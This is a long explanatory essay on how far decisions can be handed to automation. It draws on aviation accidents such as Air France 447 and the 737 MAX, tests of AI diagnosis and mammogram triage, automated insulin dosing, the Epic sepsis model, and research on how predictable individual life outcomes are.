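On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an A330 with 228 people on board, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The A330 measures airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three readings. If one reading differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both.

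This is a good defence against one bad probe. But ice crystals probably blocked the probes at the same time, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the flight controls switched to alternate law. Within moments, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. BEA estimated that the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The original fault was over within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

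The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed falls below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and stop the warning, so it fell silent as the stall deepened. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, which would have made the right action seem wrong to anyone judging by the sound.

Aviation authorities had classed a complete loss of airspeed readings as "major", because they expected pilots to recognise it and follow a known procedure. BEA found that neither co-pilot had practised that procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected, and he returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later. The crew never identified the stall. They struggled partly because they had to take over without warning from a machine that usually does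 the flying. The same problem occurs well outside aviation.

Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe after earlier icing incidents, and the airline had modified the first of its aircraft two days before the accident. The European regulator had studied the incidents and decided not to require the change.

### A false angle on the 737 MAX

A bad reading is more dangerous when the automation keeps acting on it. The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and the pilots are flying by hand. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Indonesian investigators listed this reliance among nine contributing factors to the crash, according to the summary in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

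On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and the check after installation missed the error. The official Indonesian account, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), covers the next two flights.

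On the first of them, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped this by switching off the electric motor that MCAS uses to move the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. But the captain left out of his written report that they had switched off the motor and that a stall warning had shaken his control column throughout the flight. The engineer who read the report treated the trouble as a fault in the air-pressure measurements and cleaned out the pressure lines, leaving the faulty sensor in place.

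The next morning the aircraft took off as Lion Air 610 with 189 people on board. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for six seconds and the captain trimmed it back up for seven. MCAS began another push twenty seconds after that one started. The flight recorder shows this sequence repeating while the crew dealt with several other alerts and calls from air traffic control. The aircraft crashed into the sea and nobody survived.

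Fast correction gave no protection here, because MCAS was correcting a stall that did not exist. A slower or weaker system would have left the crew more time. According to slides from SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research organisation, MCAS could command up to another 2.5 degrees of nose-down movement five seconds after a pilot had countered it, as long as the high reading persisted. The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The design had met certification requirements partly because Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation. The first crew eventually stopped MCAS with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, but the second crew did not.

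On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, and regulators grounded the type within days. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause: MCAS had again repeatedly commanded the nose down after a false angle-of-attack reading. The American accident investigators disputed parts of the report.

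Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both of the aircraft's sensors, as World of Aviation reported. If the two readings disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong, so the safe response is to switch MCAS off. With a third sensor, the system could use the reading that two sensors agree on, but this method fails when ice affects several probes at once, as it did on Air France 447.

### What pilots still decide

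The first Lion Air crew also had to decide where to land. After regaining control, the captain flew on to Jakarta with the stall warning still active. None of the three checklists the crew had completed included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, and Boeing's training manual left the choice to the captain. KNKT called the decision "highly unusual". In 27 reported cases of this warning during or shortly after take-off on Boeing 737s, 18 crews returned, three diverted, five continued and one outcome was unknown. The captain had handled an unfamiliar fault well but then made a questionable decision to continue.

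Kaliardos and Hansman give several reasons for leaving such decisions to people. Designers cannot list every emergency, and a pilot can use information that nobody planned for, such as an odd engine noise. Pilots also share the passengers' interest in surviving. American rules make the captain the final authority on the flight and let the captain deviate from the flying rules in an emergency. But Kaliardos and Hansman also cite the psychologist James Reason's objection that past experience may be of little help if every emergency is new. Unlike the neonatal nurses, pilots see few real cases of any one emergency, and in simulators they can practice only the failures that someone has imagined.

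Automation has reduced some airliner crews from three to two. Manufacturers now want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, and perhaps later to have only one pilot on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In June 2025 it concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This does not settle whether one pilot would be less safe. The difficulties included a pilot falling ill or asleep, and having no colleague to catch mistakes, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

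EASA will reconsider single-pilot operations only after manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpit" systems, including ones that monitor the pilot's health and workload and can act as a backup, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may stay in research for some years without a regulator's support. American rules also require at least two pilots on airline flights.

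Regulators have gone further with small aircraft. In 2023 China certified the EH216-S, a two-seat electric air taxi with no pilot on board. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland for a small single-engine aeroplane. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system chooses an airport, flies there and lands. Choosing the airport is a diversion decision, but the system is compared with a low baseline, because without it there may be nobody able to fly the aircraft. An airliner with one pilot, by contrast, has to be as safe as an airliner with two.

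## Diagnosing and treating a patient

Nobody can calculate how a particular patient will respond to a drug the way engineers can calculate how an aircraft will respond to its controls, so doctors rely on past cases. For diagnosis, they have many. Hospitals see people with chest pain every day, most of the causes are familiar, and a scan, a blood test or the later course of the illness often shows which one it was. Diagnosis therefore comes fairly close to meeting the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein trust experience, and it suits machines for the same reasons.

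A treatment is harder to judge than a diagnosis. When a patient recovers after a course of antibiotics, for example, the doctor doesn't learn whether the patient would have recovered anyway. Machines have done better than doctors in several recent tests of diagnosis, but there is much less evidence about what happens to patients when their care depends on a machine's answer.

### Diagnosis in the emergency department

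Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's language model o1 on 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The model and two senior physicians worked from the written record as it stood at three moments, and each time listed the likely diagnoses. Two other physicians rated the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess, they nearly always said that they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

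| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right or nearly right for 51 patients, compared with 42 for one physician and 38 for the other. Its lead was largest at triage, when the record held the least information, and the better physician had almost caught up by admission. These figures are rough because there were so few patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's result at triage runs from about 56% to 77%. The right answer was also less clear-cut than in a school exam, since the two raters gave the same quality score only 54% of the time.

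Nobody acted on the model's answers, because the hospital had already treated these patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) mentions one of them, who had lupus. The test also used only text, whereas an emergency physician can see that a patient is grey and sweating, and often has to decide who needs help first or whom to admit before anyone knows the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call the experiment a proof of concept.

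Wei Xing, one of the scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the study did not analyze which patients the model got wrong. If its errors fall mostly on elderly people or those with unusual symptoms, those patients are at risk even if the model does well on average. On a set of teaching cases in the same study, an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but this was not significantly better than the physicians' performance.

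OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models, so the accuracy figures probably understate what current systems can do with a written record. The other limits come from the design of the test, so better models do not remove them.

### Choosing the questions and tests

Doctors rarely start with a complete record, so they have to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and each answer affects the next choice. *SDBench*, a benchmark from Microsoft (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), imitates this process. The system under test starts with a short summary that does not give away the diagnosis. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals only what the system requests. If the real patient never had a requested test, the gatekeeper generates a realistic result, because a refusal could be a clue. A third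 program scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as correct.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of clinical experts who work through a case together, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Science* published the results in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

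The comparison on the difficult cases puts the physicians at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone, and the journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling. In a hospital, such a patient would see specialists, but the test included none. The emergency cases make a fairer comparison, and the machine's lead there was smaller but still large.

A language model may also have seen the answers to published cases in training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by testing o1-preview on 143 cases from the same journal. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and in 73.5% of the later ones. Chance could explain this difference, so memory is unlikely to account for most of the model's success.

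Every case in a benchmark of this kind also ends in a diagnosis. A family doctor sees many people whose symptoms will go away without treatment, and for them the main risk may be a needless biopsy. SDBench adds up the cost of the tests, which discourages ordering every test, but its cases can't show how the system would treat healthy people who are worried. Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess the same patients independently. It has not given a start date.

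An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 predicted that AI could be ready to handle "some, maybe many" clinical workflows without doctors by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote it with three co-authors, including one who runs an AI health company and another who invests in it. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations. In one of these, physicians judged that Google's system AMIE took a good medical history in 85% of 159 consultations, against 50% for physicians. The essay also argues that a doctor who supervises a better-performing machine can worsen its results. Whether this happens depends on how the two divide the work.

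### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Breast screening is a much narrower task than emergency diagnosis. Every woman has the same kind of X-ray, and the radiologist mainly decides whether to call her back for more tests. European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, although about 97% are normal. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for software that clears some mammograms on its own, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports. In 2018 American regulators had authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician.

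The software may close a scan without a radiologist only if it classifies the scan as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads every other scan, so no woman hears from the software alone that she may have cancer. The certificate covers routine screening and excludes women with symptoms. Cancer is far more common among women who have found a lump, so closing the same share of their scans would miss more cancers.

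How many scans the machine closes depends on a threshold, and an invented example shows what is at stake in choosing it. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 600 of them have cancer. The software gives each scan a suspicion score and closes every scan that scores below a threshold *t*. Let the scores of healthy women follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve shifted up by 2.5. If Φ(*t*) is the share of the standard bell curve below *t*, then

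healthy scans closed = 99,400 × Φ(*t*)
cancers closed = 600 × Φ(*t* − 2.5).

For *t* = 0, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−2.5) is about 0.0062. The machine therefore closes 49,700 healthy scans and about 4 scans of women with cancer. Raising the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | Healthy scans closed | Cancers closed | Scans left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49,700 | 4 | 50,296 |
| 0.5 | 68,731 | 14 | 31,255 |
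| 1 | 83,630 | 40 | 16,330 |
| 1.5 | 92,759 | 95 | 7,146 |

Raising the threshold saves more work, but the rate of missed cancers among the extra scans closed rises steeply. With the threshold at 0, the machine closes more than 12,000 scans for each cancer it misses. Moving from 0 to 0.5 adds one missed cancer for about every 1,900 extra scans closed, and moving from 1 to 1.5 adds one for about every 170. A programme cannot choose where to stop by calculation alone, because the choice depends on how it weighs a missed cancer against the work that radiologists could do in the time saved.

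Two radiologists would also have missed some of the cancers in the table, so not all of them are extra harm. With fewer normal scans to read, the radiologists might find more cancers in the remaining scans.

### Keeping the threshold right

Vara sets the threshold, which it calls the operating point, separately for each screening site. According to Vara's announcement, a monitoring system called ATMON then tracks changes in the mammography hardware, the health of the system and daily performance signals, as well as the rates at which the site detects cancers and calls women back. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every scan. The announcement gives no figures for the threshold or the limits.

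The example shows why a threshold needs monitoring. Suppose a site has chosen 0.5 and then buys a new X-ray machine whose images lower every score by 0.5. The unchanged threshold now works like a threshold of 1, and the software misses 40 cancers per 100,000 women instead of 14. The share of scans it closes also rises from 69% to 84%, so a simple count would reveal the change within a few hundred scans.

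A change that affects only the cancers is much harder to detect. Suppose the programme starts inviting a different age group, whose tumours are fainter on the image, and the scores fall by 0.5 only for women with cancer. The share of scans closed hardly changes. The number of cancers found falls from 586 to 560 per 100,000 women, assuming that radiologists find every cancer in the scans they read. But chance alone typically moves such a count by about 24 in either direction (the square root of 586), so even 100,000 scans might not reveal the problem. If radiologists rechecked a random 5,000 of the closed scans, they would find about three cancers, up from one, but that increase could also be due to chance.

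Vara compares its system to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots when necessary. The comparison works for a hardware fault that immediately changes the system's scores. It fits a missed cancer less well, because the cancer may not be discovered until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, often two years later.

### Trials of AI in breast screening

Vara bases its case largely on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists who used Vara's software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it. As The Next Web points out, radiologists still read every scan in the study, so it did not test the use that regulators certified. The radiologists also chose when to use the software. If they tended to use it for certain kinds of scan, that could explain part of the difference, although the researchers can partly adjust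 for this.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning women to each kind of reading by chance. Sweden's MASAI trial did this with about 106,000 women. In one group, software scored each mammogram, then two radiologists read those in the highest score category and one radiologist read each of the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the software group.

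Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. In results published in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The trial was large enough to show that the new method was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

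MASAI gives good evidence that software can decide which scans need a second radiologist. Autonomous triage is a bigger step because no radiologist looks at the scans the software clears, whereas in MASAI one could still notice a tumour that the software had scored as harmless. A randomised trial of autonomous triage would need to follow the women for years and count interval cancers among those whose scans only the software had read.

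### Choosing a treatment

Even scoring a machine's advice is hard, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on a different treatment. In another experiment, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases with questions about what to do next. It earned a median of 89% of the available points, while physicians using their usual reference materials had earned 34% in an earlier study of the same cases.

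That is a huge gap, but the scores measure agreement with a panel of 25 physicians. A biopsy can prove experts wrong about a diagnosis, but this test used the experts' opinion as the answer key, so it could not reveal whether a treatment they all favoured failed to help. It also included only five cases. The result shows that the model can reproduce what experts recommend, which is useful, especially where no expert is available.

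Some treatments are easier to guide because the doctor can measure their effect and correct the dose. Insulin for type 1 diabetes, which is adjusted by measuring blood sugar, is a clear example. People with the disease make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin damages the body over the years, and too much can make a person unconscious within hours.

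An automated insulin delivery system handles much of this with a feedback loop. A sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar every five minutes. A program predicts the level, commonly about half an hour ahead, and adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. If the predicted level is too low, the program stops the pump.

The loop resembles an autopilot's but has a far longer delay. In the simple model of an aircraft correcting its altitude, removing nine-tenths of an error without overshooting took up to five times the delay. Insulin injected under the skin takes roughly an hour to reach its main effect, so by the same calculation a correction would take up to about five hours. A meal raises blood sugar much faster, so most systems ask the user to announce each meal and give insulin in advance, which replaces some feedback with a forecast. The program also cannot remove insulin from the body,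 so it has to be cautious about adding more.

Even so, the automated loop does better than people managing their own pumps. In a six-month randomised trial published in 2019, 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either an automated system or a pump and sensor that they controlled themselves. The share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% in the other group, a difference of about two and a half hours a day. Treatment is delegated to the system, since nobody approves each dose, but the delegation covers one drug, one measurement and one target that a doctor has chosen.

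### Insulin for type 2 diabetes

Many people with type 2 diabetes take a single daily dose of slow-acting insulin. They start with a low dose and follow a simple rule, raising it in small steps until their morning blood sugar is right. A person who starts at 10 units, needs 20 and goes up by 2 units at a time will reach the right dose in 15 days if the dose goes up every three days, but in 70 days if each increase has to wait for a fortnightly call from the clinic.

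A small randomised trial published in 2023 tested whether a voice assistant could speed up dose adjustment. The assistant asked patients at home about their blood sugar and told them how to adjust the dose, following a protocol chosen by their clinicians. Patients who used it reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care, as Medical Economics reports. Fewer than half of the patients in standard care had reached their best dose when the trial ended after 56 days.

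The machine probably did better because it applied an ordinary rule frequently, measuring and acting within days while the clinic took weeks. The trial is therefore good evidence for shortening the delay in a control loop, but weak evidence about a machine's medical judgement. With 32 patients and eight weeks, it was also far too small and short to show an effect on the heart, eyes or kidneys, which blood sugar control is meant to protect.

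### The Epic sepsis model

Insulin control relies on direct measurement of glucose, the quantity being controlled. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can't be measured directly, so hospitals use models that estimate the risk from many signs in a patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their hospital. A common measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, where 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. In Michigan the figure was 63%. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis:

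patients with sepsis: 2,552, of whom the model flagged 843
alerts: 6,971, of which 843 were correct, or 12%.

A doctor would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. With so many false alarms, staff can easily start to ignore real alarms.

A model can lose accuracy in a new hospital because the patients are different, or because the staff record and test differently. Research from Michigan in 2024 suggested a further reason in the case of the Epic model. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but only 62% of the time for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when a warning could have helped most, the figure was 53%, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have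 come from the doctors' own suspicion of sepsis, which shows in the record as soon as they order tests and start treatment.

Epic has since revised the model so that hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Other sepsis models have done better. After the University of California, San Diego introduced one called COMPOSER in two emergency departments, the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital was 1.9 percentage points lower than researchers expected from earlier trends. The study compared patients before and after the introduction, so other changes in care may have contributed, but it measured deaths and not just whether alerts were correct.

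### Devices tested on patient outcomes

Very few medical AI devices have evidence of that kind. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials and published studies of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* reports that about 2.5% of the devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Twelve studies had posted results. Only three had measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital, and The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* quotes the researchers' warning that even these had modest samples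 from few places.

The true number may be somewhat higher, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found publications through automated searches and trials through links in the regulator's summaries. This method can miss a study that describes a device under another name. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* uses a looser standard and reports more testing, but still counts only 33 devices with some prospective testing among the 717 whose documents were available, or 5%. Such testing may measure accuracy without following what happens to the patients.

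American law explains much of the gap. Most of these devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. As AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* notes, this doesn't require evidence that patients do better. An accuracy test may be enough for software that sharpens an image or measures an organ, because a doctor still interprets the result. It isn't enough for a device that raises an alarm or closes a case. An accurate alarm may save nobody if the staff already know that the patient is ill or have no better treatment to offer.

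## Predicting what will happen in one person's life

A diagnosis concerns what is wrong with a patient now, but a social worker deciding which children to support may need to predict how they will be doing in six years. Each decision still concerns one person, but it is difficult because it depends on events years ahead. Researchers have tested such long-term forecasts on a detailed survey of American families and on records of the whole Dutch population, and most of the forecasts were poor.

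### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, formerly Fragile Families, follows several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used 12,942 facts recorded by age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, before the age-15 data became public. These outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, and the family's material hardship, evictions, layoffs and job training.

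The best R² was 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a layoff, R² compares the model's Brier score with the score from giving every family the same chance. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that about 21% of the families used to train the models had a layoff. Giving every family a 21% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.166, and an R² of 0.03 improves that only to 0.161.

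The winning entries were only slightly better than a regression on four variables chosen by an expert. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so when one team predicted a child's outcome badly, the others tended to as well.

### 484 outcomes at age 15

Those six outcomes could have been unrepresentative. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, again from data collected by age 9. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, then tested the best one on families whose data had not been used to select it.

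The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. A few outcomes were far more predictable:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Main caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 |
| Darkness of skin colour, as rated by the interviewer | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 |

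These are mostly physical traits or family circumstances that had taken shape by age 9. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes about parents alone and 0.02 for outcomes about the child alone. Adults' lives may be more settled than teenagers', though the data don't rule out other explanations. Scales that combine several answers were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes, probably because the quirks of individual answers partly cancel out.

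The elaborate models predicted only slightly better than a simple baseline. Cantrell and colleagues' baseline was a regression on the single variable most closely related to each outcome. The winning model's R² was higher than the baseline's by a median of only 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was 0.06.

Height was only an apparent exception. The winning model scored 0.62 and the baseline 0.33, but the baseline used only the child's sex. When the researchers added how tall the child had been for their age at 9, the two-variable model also scored 0.62.

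These results come from 2,121 families, half of the sample, because the researchers are saving the other half for a final check. The researchers did not test newer methods, such as models already trained on many other tables of data. Social services also often forecast only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. However, the test was easier in one respect because all the children belonged to one generation, so the models were not tested under conditions that had changed since their training.

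### Births in the Netherlands

A sample of a few thousand families might just be too small. A Dutch competition removed that limit by giving researchers government registers, which record income, work, housing and family for the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All of them could use a survey, and a smaller group also used the registers.

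The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. Precision is the share of people the model picked out who did have a child. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

It reaches 1 only when both are perfect, and a model can't score high by flagging everyone or by flagging only the few surest cases.

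| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of the sample who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 using a few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Out of 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best model identified 96 of them, missed 54, and wrongly picked out about 79 others.

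A high F1 score is easier to reach when births are more common, so the two scores are not directly comparable. With the share of births made equal, the best survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the register model. When both models made forecasts for the same people, the register model had larger errors.

The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. People know things about their plans and relationships that tax records don't contain. A model using only the stated intentions scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey entries beat it.

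More cases would probably not have helped much, since the register model improved little with data on more than about 100,000 people. The best register model was an ensemble of decision trees, which outperformed more elaborate methods. A language model adapted to life histories and a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57. These entries date from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. However, the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, which suggests that the records lacked the necessary information.

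### Estimating the ceiling

Some of the error must be due to chance, because two couples with identical plans and equally good health can conceive years apart. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much this matters by simulating a population in which they knew everything except the luck of the draw:

1. They took 1,231 women from the survey whose age, partnership status and intentions they knew, and drew from this group repeatedly at random to build an artificial population.
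2. They gave each artificial person a random level of fertility and a random age of sterility, based on medical research. The monthly chance of conceiving fell with age.
3. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive every month. After each conception, chance decided whether the pregnancy led to a live birth, with odds that depended on age.
4. Nobody else had a child, except for some people with partners who had one through contraceptive failure, again at random.
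5. The researchers fitted a model to part of this population, using only age, partnership and intentions, and calculated its F1 on the rest.

In this artificial world, only those three facts and chance affect who has a child. A model given those facts can therefore be wrong only because of chance, so its F1 score estimates the predictive ceiling.

A simplified version shows where the number comes from. The best rule is roughly to predict a child for everyone who is trying. Let *q* be the share of them who succeed within the three years, and let *s* be the share of all births that result from contraceptive failure. The rule's precision is then *q*. Its recall is 1 − *s*, because it misses every birth from contraceptive failure. This gives

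ceiling = 2*q*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*q* + 1 − *s*).

Nobody knows *s* exactly. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but not all of these result from contraceptive failure, so the researchers tried values from 1% to 17%. If *q* is 0.94, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.96 for *s* = 0.01 and 0.88 for *s* = 0.17. These ceilings match the simulation's results for the registers; for the survey, the simulation gave 0.94 and 0.86.

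The best survey model scored 0.76, which is below even the lower ceiling. Its precision was already 91%, so most of the gap is in recall, which would have to rise from 66% to between 83% and 99%. Over all the rounds of the survey competition, the teams raised recall by only 8 percentage points.

Better data or methods might close part of this gap, but some of it could be due to chance events that the simulation leaves out. The simulated couples never separate, lose a job or change their minds. Because of such omissions, Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is more likely too high than too low. It could also be too low, because a medical test might reveal some of the differences in fertility that they treated as random. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the survey test included only 395 people. The 95% interval for the best model runs from 0.68 to 0.83, which overlaps with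 the interval for the lower ceiling, starting at 0.81.

The gap for the registers is much wider, 0.59 against a ceiling of at least 0.88. But that ceiling assumes that the forecaster knows people's intentions, which the registers don't contain. Part of the gap therefore comes from not asking people what they intend, and the ceiling for forecasts based on the registers alone would be lower.

### Whether lives are inherently unpredictable

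Researchers disagree about what such low scores mean. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the origins of the errors in forecasts of school grades. They began by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded facts are identical. Learning error is the difference between the average outcome for such people and the forecaster's estimate of it.

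Collecting more cases reduces only the learning error. Collecting more facts about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but it may increase the learning error, because fewer people match on every fact in a longer list. Even if an expert cut the Challenge's facts to 1,000, a model that used them only singly and in pairs would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children.

The team then interviewed 40 families from the survey, many of them chosen because the child's grades had been far better or worse than the best model predicted. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after she turned 9 her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. On a scale of 1 to 4, the model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he worked in the basement, where he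 often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.

In other cases, the missing fact was already true by age 9. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble, which no interviewer had recorded. Hennessey and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but Hennessey had said only that they were "not very close", the lowest answer available. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71.

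These after-the-fact explanations make the sources of error believable, but they don't show how much of the total error each source causes.

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to calling any of this error irreducible. They argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information someone has, and that the limit on predictive accuracy is unknowable because nobody can know what information or methods will become available. They also worry that calling outcomes unpredictable could discourage people from using forecasts to prevent harm.

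New kinds of information sometimes improve forecasts. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that forecasts based on essays by British children born in 1958 were nearly as accurate as, or better than, those based on genetic data or expert assessment. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point to a study of people in their forties that reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages. They argue that low scores would prove inherent unpredictability only if the data were plentiful and no important fact was missing. The Challenge doesn't meet this standard, because it had three times as many facts about each family as it had families. They accept the weaker conclusion that forecasts of individual lives from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

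Yan and Rahal disagree with Lundberg and colleagues less than it seems. Lundberg and colleagues say irreducible error depends on which facts the forecaster has, so they too expect it to shrink when someone records better ones. A better survey could have included Lola's neighbour, but it is hard to see what a survey of 9-year-olds could have asked to predict the unexpected death of Bella's father years later. Yan and Rahal are right that today's scores don't set a permanent limit on accuracy, but anyone deciding about a child has to use the information available at the time.

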